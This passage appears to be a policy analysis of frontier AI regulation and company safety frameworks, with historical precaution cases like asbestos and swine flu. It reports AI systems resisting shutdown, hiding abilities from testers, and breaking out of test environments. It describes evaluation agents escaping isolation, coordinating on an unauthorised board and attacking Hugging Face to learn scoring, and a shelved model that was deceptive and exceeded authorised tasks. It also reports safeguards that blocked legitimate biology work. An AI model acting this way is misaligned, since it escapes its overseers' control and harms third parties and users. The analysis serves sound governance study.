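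The Code comes closer to precaution than anything else in force. Its preamble mentions the precautionary principle for risks that science cannot yet fully assess, and the fourth step can stop a training run. But each company sets its own tiers and decides what is acceptable, so a developer that trusts its low estimates can still write criteria that let it continue. Signatories also don't have to consider whether a less hazardous product would meet the same need.

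It is also unclear what companies must report. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* discusses several 2026 incidents involving OpenAI's systems. OpenAI did not report one, which affected the software library service RubyGems, and has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal. The institute thinks legal uncertainty may be part of the reason. If companies don't report such events, the Commission loses the closest thing it has to a record of past failures.

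### California and New York

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It covers companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. That threshold is ten times the EU's, so the 200-billion-parameter model above would fall below it. Most of the law's duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three things:

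- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight;
- a model that evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition has no probability threshold, which suits the weapon entry. But it leaves out both harm that builds up over many small incidents and help based on information that was already public in much the same form.

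SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, protects unreleased weights, and reviews its assessments before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. The developer must also send the state summaries of its assessments of internal use, normally every three months. These duties begin before release, but they hardly restrict what the developer chooses to train. The law doesn't forbid a framework that treats an unknown probability as a low one. A developer breaks the law if it departs from its framework or makes misleading statements about the risk, and the fine is at most $1 million per violation.

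New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The governor signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. The amended act drops the ban and largely follows California's definitions and duties, but it sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

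Illinois has since passed a frontier safety bill too, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) expect California's choices in carrying out its law to matter well beyond the state.

### A federal duty of care?

Under Executive Order 14409, the White House runs a voluntary review of frontier models before their release. In August, five senators complained that the oversight was unpredictable and its standards opaque (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026).

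Members of Congress have proposed binding rules, some of which would replace the state laws. A draft from June would restrict state regulation of frontier models for three years. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would override state laws, let the government block a release, and put companies under a "duty of care". Under that duty, the commerce secretary could ask a developer to prove that it was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026).

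A duty of care would be stronger than a duty to publish, since a company couldn't meet it by writing a weak framework and sticking to it. But "reasonable" may bring the missing probability back in. American judges have long used a test from a 1947 case about a runaway barge, in which someone is negligent if

burden of the precaution < probability of harm × size of the loss

This test has the same problem as the register. If the expected death toll for the weapon entry is anywhere between 10 and 100,000, a court could find almost any expensive precaution reasonable or unreasonable. Lawmakers could avoid this by listing precautions that the duty always includes.

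### Voluntary guidance in the United States

NIST, the US standards agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework defines risk much as the EU does, and a large part of it is about deciding which risks to treat first. It also warns that being unable to measure a risk doesn't mean the risk is high or low. Where "catastrophic risks are present", it advises developers to stop development and deployment safely until they can manage those risks.

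While NIST was still drafting its AI Risk Management Framework, Anthony Barrett, Dan Hendrycks and two colleagues wrote *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (2022) to make such principles usable. They advised developers to identify unintended uses and misuses as well as the intended use, to include in every risk assessment the factors that could make a harm catastrophic, and to report those factors to others. A team that did this would at least not overlook the weapon entry because of its score.

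Barrett and other researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, turned the guidance into a detailed profile for general-purpose models in 2023 and updated it in 2025. NIST's profile for generative AI, published in July 2024, lists information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as one of twelve risks. The agency also drafted guidance on misuse, in which it advises developers to estimate a model's dangerous abilities before they build it. Following these documents is voluntary, but SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they use national and international standards, so a company that ignores the guidance may have to say so publicly.

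### China

China's main document on AI safety is also voluntary. TC260, a national standards committee, released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on 14 September under the guidance of the country's internet regulator, as Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports. In CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng explains that the framework isn't mandatory but that regulators can use it to assess companies.

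The framework grades risks by where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it. None of these is a probability, although wide use makes harm more likely. A developer can therefore grade a planned system without any record of failures. The framework also calls for shared principles on catastrophic AI risk, prompt measures against risks to human survival, and human control of AI. It describes models that resisted shutdown, hid their abilities from testers, or broke out of test environments to improve their scores. Companies should build safety into each step from design to retirement, according to CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026).

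China's binding rules are narrower. Since August 2023, companies have needed a security assessment before they offer the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The rules exempt research on systems the public can't use, so they don't cover training or internal use.

Ethics review measures that took effect in December 2023 require universities, research institutes and companies to have an ethics committee if their AI research touches on sensitive areas. The committee reviews a project before it begins and asks, among other things, whether its benefits justify its risks. Outside experts must also review the committee's decision for a short list of activities, including highly autonomous decision systems in settings where safety is at stake and algorithms that can mobilise public opinion.

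Of these rules, this one comes closest to technology assessment in its timing, because someone outside the project team can reject the project while it is still a plan. But the committee usually belongs to the organisation that wants to do the research. The AI items on the list also don't cover help with weapons, so the invented team's model might get outside review for its possible effect on public opinion rather than for its biology skills.

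### Proposals to classify AI by hazard

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal from November, would remove likelihood from the classification. Government agencies would define AI hazard levels covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the safeguards each level requires. They would have six months to publish the levels.

Nuclear hazard categories and biosafety levels are the models for this approach. The US Department of Energy sorts its nuclear facilities by whether an escape of material, with no safeguard working, would cause serious harm beyond the site, across the site, or only close by. The category depends mainly on how much radioactive material a building holds. A laboratory's biosafety level depends on how dangerous its microbes are and what the staff do with them. The highest level is for microbes that are often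 deadly and have no vaccine or treatment. Under either system, a manager cannot get a lower rating by arguing that an accident is unlikely.

For the weapon entry, such a scale would assign the model a level based on what it could do for an attacker with every safeguard switched off. Federal examiners working inside the company during development would then check that the safeguards match that level. This is precautionary in that severity alone triggers the duty. The decision about what is dangerous would also move from the company to the government.

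The comparison with nuclear material is weakest on measurement. An inspector can weigh plutonium, but tests of a model establish only a minimum for what it can do. The examiners would need a rule for doubtful cases, such as assigning the higher level until tests show otherwise. The agencies could build the first version of the scale around properties that are easier to check, such as whether the weights are public and what the training data contain.

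Microsoft also calls for stronger rules in *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026). One chapter title calls for legal limits on developing and using the most dangerous capabilities, but the executive summary is more cautious and proposes an "evidence-based conversation" about whether to put any of them off-limits. The summary is firmer that governments should be required to test the most advanced models before release, and that they should limit AI systems that do AI research by themselves, tightening the limits as the systems become more capable and autonomous.

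Microsoft also wants legislators to create emergency powers in advance. A government would first demand information, tests or safeguards, and could then restrict access to computing power. These powers would help with Collingridge's dilemma because the authority to act would exist before anyone knew exactly what it would be needed for. The testing duty helps the invented team less, because a test just before release can't prevent the company from having a dangerous model.

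Neither proposal requires companies to look for less hazardous alternatives, although a technology assessment would, and REACH does for some chemicals. No AI law or proposal described here would require the team to explain why a refund chatbot needs knowledge of virology.

### Does a vague duty only produce paperwork?

Critics of these laws can point out that a duty to "assess and mitigate" is easy to meet on paper. METR (2025), which evaluates frontier models, has published a sample safety framework with example wording and blanks for a company to fill in, based mainly on the EU's Code and partly on SB 53. METR doesn't promise that the framework would satisfy either law, and doesn't believe that it reduces risks to acceptable levels. The headings of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also follow the Code's steps closely, from identifying systemic risks to deciding which are acceptable.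 One would expect this if the Code had changed how companies document their decisions, whether or not it had changed the decisions.

The objection has some force, but publishing a promise makes it easier to enforce. Once the invented team has published a promise to stop at a score of 50, an employee can report that it continued at 55, and California's attorney general can sue. This only works if the promise is specific. A framework that commits the company to "appropriate measures" gives the attorney general very little to enforce, and current law lets the company choose the wording.

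One remedy is to take the choice away from the company. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups urged the Senate to let the government set binding standards and to require independent audits. The federal draft from June includes a version of the audit requirement. Roll Call (2026) reports that large developers would have to hire a licensed verification organisation to check twice a year whether they complied and whether their framework was adequate. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

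But auditors need standards to apply. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed federal framework because its main requirements, including evaluations of severe risks and outside audits, rely on methods that don't exist yet. For example, there are no agreed measures of loss of control and no body of certified assessors. Without these, an audit could add only paperwork and a second signature.

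Lawmakers could start with duties that an auditor can already check. The invented team, for example, might have to test data exclusion on small models against a minimum result fixed in advance. An auditor could find out whether the team ran the test, and whether it stopped if the result fell short, without needing a theory of biological risk. Rules this specific would go out of date quickly, so a regulator would need the power to change them without a new law.

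The UK has no comparable statute, but its lawmakers are considering similar questions. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in British regulation. The missing measures include a definition of acceptable risk, controls on training and internal use, evidence of safety before release, a power to stop, and stronger safeguards for irreversible releases. A rule on irreversible release would be among the easiest to enforce, because a regulator can see whether a company has published its weights. However, the rule would have to apply before publication.

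## What have AI developers done when they could not rule out severe harm?

Most laws on frontier models require a company to follow a safety framework it wrote itself, so how the weapon entry is treated depends heavily on what these frameworks contain. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published such a framework, starting with Anthropic in September 2023.

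Under these frameworks, a company defines a capability threshold, tests its models for that ability, and applies stronger safeguards to any model that reaches it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It crosses the upper one if a well-funded team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist to develop a new weapon with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19.

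Neither threshold depends on how likely anyone is to attempt an attack. A capability threshold uses only the first of the three probabilities in Wisakanto and colleagues' formula, the probability that a dangerous ability exists. That is the only one of the three that a company can investigate by testing its model.

### Doubt as the trigger

Tests often leave even that first probability unclear. Anthropic explained in May 2025 that its policy required stronger safeguards if a model had reached a threshold or if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it.

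Suppose the invented team considers a score of 60 on its biology test dangerous. Its model scores 52, but the testers think that better prompts and tools could add up to 12 points. If the team acted on its best estimate, it would not add extra safeguards. Anthropic's rule requires them, because the model's true level could be 64. If further testing reduced the possible gain to 5 points, the highest plausible score would be 57, and the team could drop the safeguards.

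Uncertainty is therefore a reason to add safeguards under this rule. In the risk register, by contrast, the weapon entry came last because the team had no evidence for a higher likelihood. The rule also gives a company a reason to pay for better tests. But somebody still has to decide how much doubt is enough to require safeguards, since nobody can rule out an ability completely. They have to estimate roughly how likely the model is to have the ability, but not what unknown attackers intend.

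### What the frameworks promise now

Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that general commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

The version in force since July 2026 separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the industry. For the lower weapons threshold, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing safeguards. It recommends a more demanding standard for the industry, under which a developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but does not guarantee it. It argues that if one developer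 paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace.

Anthropic still commits to delaying development in two situations, both involving models that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. In the first, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic's own safeguards are weaker. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. It has no duty to delay when it is unsure about competitors, whereas uncertainty about a model was previously enough to trigger safeguards. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

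Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, has "critical" capability levels for severe risks and, since April, "tracked" levels for significant risks that appear earlier. Google also sets alert thresholds below the critical levels so that it knows when a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. The invented team's limit of 50 serves the same purpose. When a model crosses an alert threshold, Google analyses the risk and writes a response plan. If it judges that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, the plan may be just to move the alert threshold.

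For misuse, Google has to judge its deployment safeguards adequate before it releases a model outside the company, but not before it uses the model internally or develops it further. A team following this framework could therefore train a model with dangerous biology skills as long as it protected the weights. Google also considers what other public models can do, reasoning that one more release adds little risk if those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. That may be true of each release alone, but every developer can make the same argument, and if they all do, none of them has to add safeguards.

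OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that its Preparedness Framework, last revised in April 2025, is still the basis of its approach. The framework covers biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities, each with a "high" and a "critical" threshold. According to AINews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, considers the revised structure an improvement but objects that the sections on safeguards barely specify how sure the company must be that the safeguards work, which makes it hard to show that OpenAI has broken a promise.

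### The first precautionary releases

Anthropic first applied its stronger safeguards, called ASL-3, when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic had run trials of how much the model helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon, given it long virology tasks, and had experts probe it. From these results, Anthropic's *System card* (2025) concluded that the company could not rule out the kind of help that ASL-3 was meant to prevent, though it did rule out the need for the next level of safeguards. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 at the same time with only the baseline safeguards.

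The new safeguards included classifiers, separate AI models that read requests and answers as they appear and block a narrow class of weapons-related content. Anthropic also applied more than 100 security controls, one of which limits how fast data can leave the servers that hold the weights. A thief would need about 17 minutes to send out a terabyte of weights at a gigabyte per second, but more than 11 days at a megabyte per second, which would give security staff time to notice.

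Anthropic reported moderate extra computing costs and said that the classifiers might occasionally block legitimate questions. It could add the safeguards without delaying the release because it had started on them early. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it began the work in anticipation of future models, when its most recent model did not need the safeguards. Starting early was arguably more precautionary than the decision in May, because a company that starts building safeguards only when its tests become inconclusive has to choose between delaying a release and releasing the model unprotected.

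About a week before the release, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the weapons scenario involves many people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the safeguards than through theft. The argument is coherent, but it would have been more convincing if Anthropic had made the change well before it had to meet the standard.

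In July 2025 OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. OpenAI reported in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, its threshold for "high" capability. The company treated the model as high-capability anyway and added refusal training, constant monitoring and action against suspicious accounts. These precautions cost OpenAI some money and lost it some users' goodwill, but it still released the product.

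In both cases, the company had already built the model. Because it could not rule out severe harm, it changed how it released the model, but any dangerous ability remained in the weights.

### Astra: acting during development

OpenAI acted earlier with Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes how, after a few days of tests in August 2026, the company decided overnight that it could not rule out a critical level of cyber capability. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and write working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI had assessed earlier models as no more than "high".

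OpenAI tightened isolation, restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent, including in training and evaluation. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. The company lost research time as a result, in addition to holding back the large reinforcement learning run that month.

In September, OpenAI announced that the model had reached the critical threshold. If the company had waited for that conclusion instead of acting on preliminary results in August, its staff would have spent weeks using a critical-level model under weaker controls. This is only one case, so it doesn't show how often such doubts turn out to be right.

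Later in September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, reported that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. The problem was therefore the model's behaviour rather than a dangerous capability. OpenAI lost a product just before launch, although it released another version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The decision is good evidence that a leading company will sometimes give up a release because of a test result. But the precaution came late, because OpenAI had already paid to train the model and had taken the risks of having it inside the company.

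### The biology judgements of 2026

By 2026 Anthropic was treating its strongest models as past the lower weapons threshold, and the open question was whether they had crossed the upper one. In June it judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. On 1 September it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, with some uncertainty.

Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 again put the model above the lower threshold and below the upper one. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shared several of the weaknesses that had kept that model below the upper threshold. Relying on such a comparison is reasonable once but risky if developers do it for every new model. If each model is 15% better than the last, every step looks modest, but the ability doubles after five steps.

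There is more public detail on Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. Teams used the model on hard scientific tasks, one of them about viruses that infect bacteria, and experts graded their reports. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the main results:

- The graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5.
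- Of the 16 participants in the virus task, 13 thought they could not have finished within the 16 hours allowed without the model.
- No report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.
- The model cited papers that were only loosely relevant and overrated the novelty of small changes to existing work.

The first two results suggest that the model saves experts a lot of time, and the other two suggest that it can't replace their judgement. Anthropic concluded that the model was still below the upper threshold, and Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews these documents in detail, agrees. But he wants to know what result would have changed that conclusion. He also doubts that the method would predict a step change, because someone may find a way around the models' typical failures. This could happen after release and without a new model, for example if a team worked out which parts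 of the job to leave to a human expert.

Under the 2025 rule, a "much less clear" judgement might well have triggered the next level of safeguards. The practical difference may be small, though. Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use at the upper threshold, and it had already given Opus 5.5 and two earlier models "expanded" biological safeguards. So it seems to have taken part of the precaution without declaring that the model had crossed the threshold.

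These safeguards hindered biologists most. *Fable is not a useful model* (Patro, 2026) describes a genomics researcher's request to Claude Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 for general use, on the day Anthropic released it. The researcher wanted help translating a program that measures gene activity into another programming language, but the safeguards immediately rejected the request and offered an older model instead. In August, Anthropic cut blocks in biology by about 85% but still barred work such as virology and toxicology, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). Since November, organisations doing biomedical research have been able to apply for Mythos 5.2, the same model as Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards (Anthropic, 2026, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*).

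This is close to the hypothetical team's plan to serve shops and drug researchers separately, except that both groups use the same weights. Because the blocks were outside the model, Anthropic could correct its mistake within two months, but anyone who stole the weights would have the model's full abilities.

### When the test itself did the harm

All these decisions depended on tests, and in July 2026 a test caused a security breach when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. The agents were supposed to be isolated. METR, which investigated in August, found that about 1,200 of them had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 took part in the attack. Most seemed to be trying to find out how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI has said that Astra was not involved.

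A framework that applies safeguards only after a test shows a dangerous ability provides no protection during the test. To measure whether a model can attack well-defended systems, testers have to let it try, often with its refusals switched off. They should therefore choose safeguards for the test based on the ability they are testing for, before they know whether the model has it.

The number of agents matters as well. Suppose each agent has a one in a thousand chance of finding a way out, independently of the others. With 1,200 agents, the chance that at least one succeeds is

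1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 70%

If the agents can exchange messages, one agent getting past a barrier may be enough for all of them. So a barrier that holds in a thousand separate trials can still be inadequate for a large evaluation.

Isolation is still worthwhile, but a team should plan for it to fail. The team can keep real passwords and valuable systems out of the agents' reach, monitor communication between agents as well as each agent's actions, and start with a few agents before running a thousand. It should not treat isolation and monitoring as independent safeguards if an agent that defeats one could switch off the other.

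### Proposals to slow the frontier

In late 2026, leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic proposed going beyond safeguards for single models. The Next Web reported on 30 November that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI wanted developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the yardstick, a measure of how well a model predicts text:

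perplexity = 1 / (geometric average of the probabilities the model gave to the actual next tokens)

If a model gives the next three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4, the same as for a choice among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

Developers can usually forecast this figure from the size of a planned run. The invented team would therefore know at the concept stage whether its model would pass the limit, and would have to prepare its safety argument before paying for the training. None of the three frameworks has such a clear trigger at that stage. But the measure is not specific to biology. Leaving the most dangerous documents out of the training data would hardly change a model's perplexity on ordinary text, so models trained with and without them would face the same limit.

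Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December by publishing his company's perplexity figures and offering to work with OpenAI. He argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. The last objection is the most serious for safety, because a company could stop just short of the limit and then use reinforcement learning to make the model better at tasks without making it better at predicting text. The company would then be doing more of the training in which models act with little supervision. A limit on total computing power would be harder to avoid this way but would not reflect improvements in training methods.

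*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but thinks companies need to slow down enough to stay safe. The legislation he outlines has five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators based inside companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a limit on the overall pace of frontier AI development. Anthropic has begun working with evaluators who have access similar to that of its employees.

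For a team at the concept stage, the evaluators might make the most difference. Before a general product is trained, an evaluator inside the company could ask why its training data needs to include virology. An outsider who sees only the finished model would not have that chance. The company might not have to answer, because Amodei's outline would leave the evaluators' powers to legislators.

### Companies as their own judges

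*Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan, compares AI with nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, and finds that government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk in those sectors. US nuclear operators, for example, must show that the chance of damage to a reactor's core is below one in 10,000 per year. AI developers mostly set their own thresholds, decide whether they have reached them, and change them when they choose. The review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the new tracked levels but criticises Google for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

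Anthropic has published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy in less than three years, five of them in 2026. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks the February rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. In an earlier review of its own conduct, Anthropic (2026) found that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had run some others without basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities. These lapses were small, and the public knows about them only because the company reported them.

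Outside testing is still limited. METR (2026) examined Opus 5.5 before its release, unpaid and with ten business days of access. It covered AI research, not biology, and did not try to verify whether Anthropic had complied with its policy. Anthropic could review and edit the published summary, although METR approved the final text. Anthropic's current policy requires a full external review only if a model crosses the threshold for automating AI research and the company has also removed important information from its public risk report. A disputed biology judgement does not by itself require a review, but a trust that helps oversee the company can request one.

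The companies reasonably reply to some of this that tests go out of date quickly, and that a fixed list of safeguards can be too strict in one place and too weak in another. Google adds that some safeguards protect society only if all the relevant developers provide similar protection. Anthropic thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which safety arguments are adequate. For now, its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision. If the company's argument rests mainly on competitors being just as risky, its board and the trust must also approve.

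That reply justifies updating a test when someone finds a better one. It is a much weaker defence of relaxing a requirement shortly before it would apply, because the company then has the strongest motive to find the requirement unreasonable. A developer could address much of the criticism by requiring an outside body to approve any change that makes its framework less strict, while making stricter changes on its own.

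### Precaution, or ranking with fewer levels?

The frameworks are precautionary because they base the choice of which abilities a company looks for on the size of the possible harm and, at their best, treat doubt as a reason to add safeguards. A team using the UK toolkit could have ignored the weapon entry because it scored 5, but any of the three frameworks would have required the team to test for it.

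In other respects the frameworks resemble a ranking with two or three levels. Google deems a model acceptable if it reaches no threshold, so the decision depends on the test results. A company that allows for competitors' behaviour is also weighing how much risk it adds, which makes likelihood a factor again. Developers mostly use the frameworks to decide which safeguards a given ability needs, rather than whether the product needs that ability. The frameworks include the pre-agreed consequences that von Gleich found missing from the rules on modified organisms, but not his search for less hazardous alternatives.

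*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) would rely more on numerical estimates. It recommends that companies sort systems by expected harm where they can estimate it, as may be possible for cyberattacks, and use scenarios or capability thresholds where they can't. For biological weapons, the estimates would still be too uncertain to justify waiting. But the paper also recommends sorting a system before pretraining by the abilities its developers expect it to have, which doesn't require estimating the probability of an attack. The invented team could do this now. It plans to give its model strong biology skills and can't rule out that these would take the model past Anthropic's lower threshold, so it should either have the matching safeguards ready before the large run or change the plan.

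## Has early precaution been worth its cost?

The hypothetical team would spend money and time, and might lose customers, if it prepared the safeguards early or changed its plan. Governments and scientists have faced similar choices about asbestos, petrol additives and genetic engineering, and their experience offers some guidance on whether early precaution is worthwhile. But most of the people who compiled this history were looking for disasters, so it shows the harm from waiting more clearly than the losses from acting early.

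### The price of waiting

The European Environment Agency published its "Late lessons from early warnings" histories in two volumes, in 2001 and 2013. In most of them, someone reported a hazard, the authorities did little for years or decades, and the harm spread. In *More or less precaution?*, a chapter reviewing both volumes, David Gee finds precautionary action in only five of 34 cases.

Gee and Greenberg's *Asbestos* begins in 1898, when Lucy Deane, one of the first women to inspect British factories, reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers' lungs. A French inspector described about 50 deaths among textile workers in 1906, and by 1918 North American insurers were refusing to cover people who worked with asbestos. Britain regulated the dust in 1931 but brought only two prosecutions in the next 37 years. By 1964 most experts accepted that asbestos also caused mesothelioma, a cancer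 that usually kills within a year. Britain and the EU adopted full bans in 1998–99, a century after Deane's report. Gee and Greenberg put the likely toll in the EU at 250,000 to 400,000 deaths over the following decades. Scientific American's *Asbestos Is Finally Banned in the U.S* cites an estimate of more than 40,000 worker deaths in 2019.

A Dutch study for Greenpeace estimated that if the Netherlands had banned asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993, it would have had about 34,000 fewer victims, out of an expected 52,600, and saved 41 billion guilders. But the link with mesothelioma was already well established by 1965, so these figures measure the harm from ignoring proof. We can only guess how much acting on Deane's first suspicion would have saved.

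The diseases take 10 to 40 years to appear, and factories became less dusty in the meantime, so managers could always reply that the evidence reflected past conditions. AI developers can give the same reply after a few months, because most test results concern a model they are about to replace.

Evidence on leaded petrol was slow to arrive. Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, report that many experts warned of the danger at an American hearing in 1925. From then until the 1970s the industry had a near-monopoly on research, so regulators had little independent evidence to act on. The phase-out began in the 1970s, and Europe completed most of its own between 1998 and 2005. The harm is hard to measure because lead mostly did slight damage to children's brains across whole populations.

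Governments acted faster on CFCs, although not before 13 years had passed:

| Hazard | Early warning | Main action | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos | 1898 | Bans in Britain and the EU, 1998–99 | 250,000–400,000 expected deaths in the EU |
| Leaded petrol | 1925 | Phase-out from the 1970s; Europe 1998–2005 | Damage to the nervous system, above all in children |
| CFCs | 1974 | International treaty, 1987 | Treaty avoided an estimated 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts |

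The estimate for CFCs comes from a United Nations study cited by the health network CHE (2013). Johnson & Johnson removed CFCs from its aerosols in 1977, before the treaty and eight years before anyone discovered the ozone hole.

### How many alarms were false?

These cases can't show how often precaution is worthwhile, because the editors chose most of them for their bad outcomes. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *More late lessons from early warnings* describes the European Environment Agency's first volume as a study of technologies with unintended and unwelcome consequences. R. L. Maynard, who reviewed that volume for a medical journal, thought it was meant to encourage regulators to apply the precautionary principle.

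Suppose scientists issue 1,000 warnings and 50 prove right. A historian who studies 34 of those 50 disasters will find an early warning every time, and would find the same if the 50 had come from 100,000 warnings. Someone who has just received a warning therefore can't use these histories to estimate how likely it is to prove right.

The agency's editors had asked industry for examples of needless precaution and received none they considered suitable. For the second volume, Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, collected 88 cases that critics had called overreactions. They counted a case as a false alarm if it met two conditions. Regulators must have taken measures against a suspected risk, and later evidence must give at least "high confidence" (67–95%) that the activity did not pose that risk. Their verdicts were:

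| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 |
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 |
| Regulators never acted on the alarm | 11 |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Trade-off between two risks | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

The four false alarms are less than 5% of the 88 cases, but most of the other 84 are not successes for precaution. Among just the 28 real risks and four false alarms, one in eight is a false alarm. If regulators had acted on all 32 unsettled cases and half of those proved harmless, false alarms would make up 20 out of 64, or 31%.

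The 28 "real" risks are open to dispute too. In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) responded to the journal version of the review, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). He objected that it sometimes treated a regulator's deliberately cautious assumption, or an ambiguous statistical association, as proof of danger. By those criteria, a risk that doesn't exist can count as real. Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and they published the full list so that others could try.

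Any review of this kind would miss some false alarms, because a strict ban can prevent people from collecting the evidence that it was unnecessary, and because few critics complain about products that nobody made. The review is fairly good evidence that many of the critics' favourite examples are weak, but it does not establish how common false alarms are.

### What one false alarm cost

In 1976 a new strain of influenza infected twelve soldiers at an American base and killed one. The strain resembled the virus behind the 1918 pandemic, so the US government set out to vaccinate the entire population. Swine flu never returned, but about 40 million people received the vaccine. Roughly one in 100,000 to 200,000 of them developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, compared with fewer than one in a million of the unvaccinated.

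The programme and the lawsuits cost about $224 million. The 1968 pandemic had cost the United States $3.9 billion and 33,000 lives. If the vaccine could have prevented a repeat completely, then on money alone it was worth buying at any probability above

224 ÷ 3,900 ≈ 6%

If the vaccine had prevented only half the losses, the break-even point would be about 11%. Officials had reason to think the risk was higher, since no new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic. So the decision was reasonable even though it turned out to be unnecessary.

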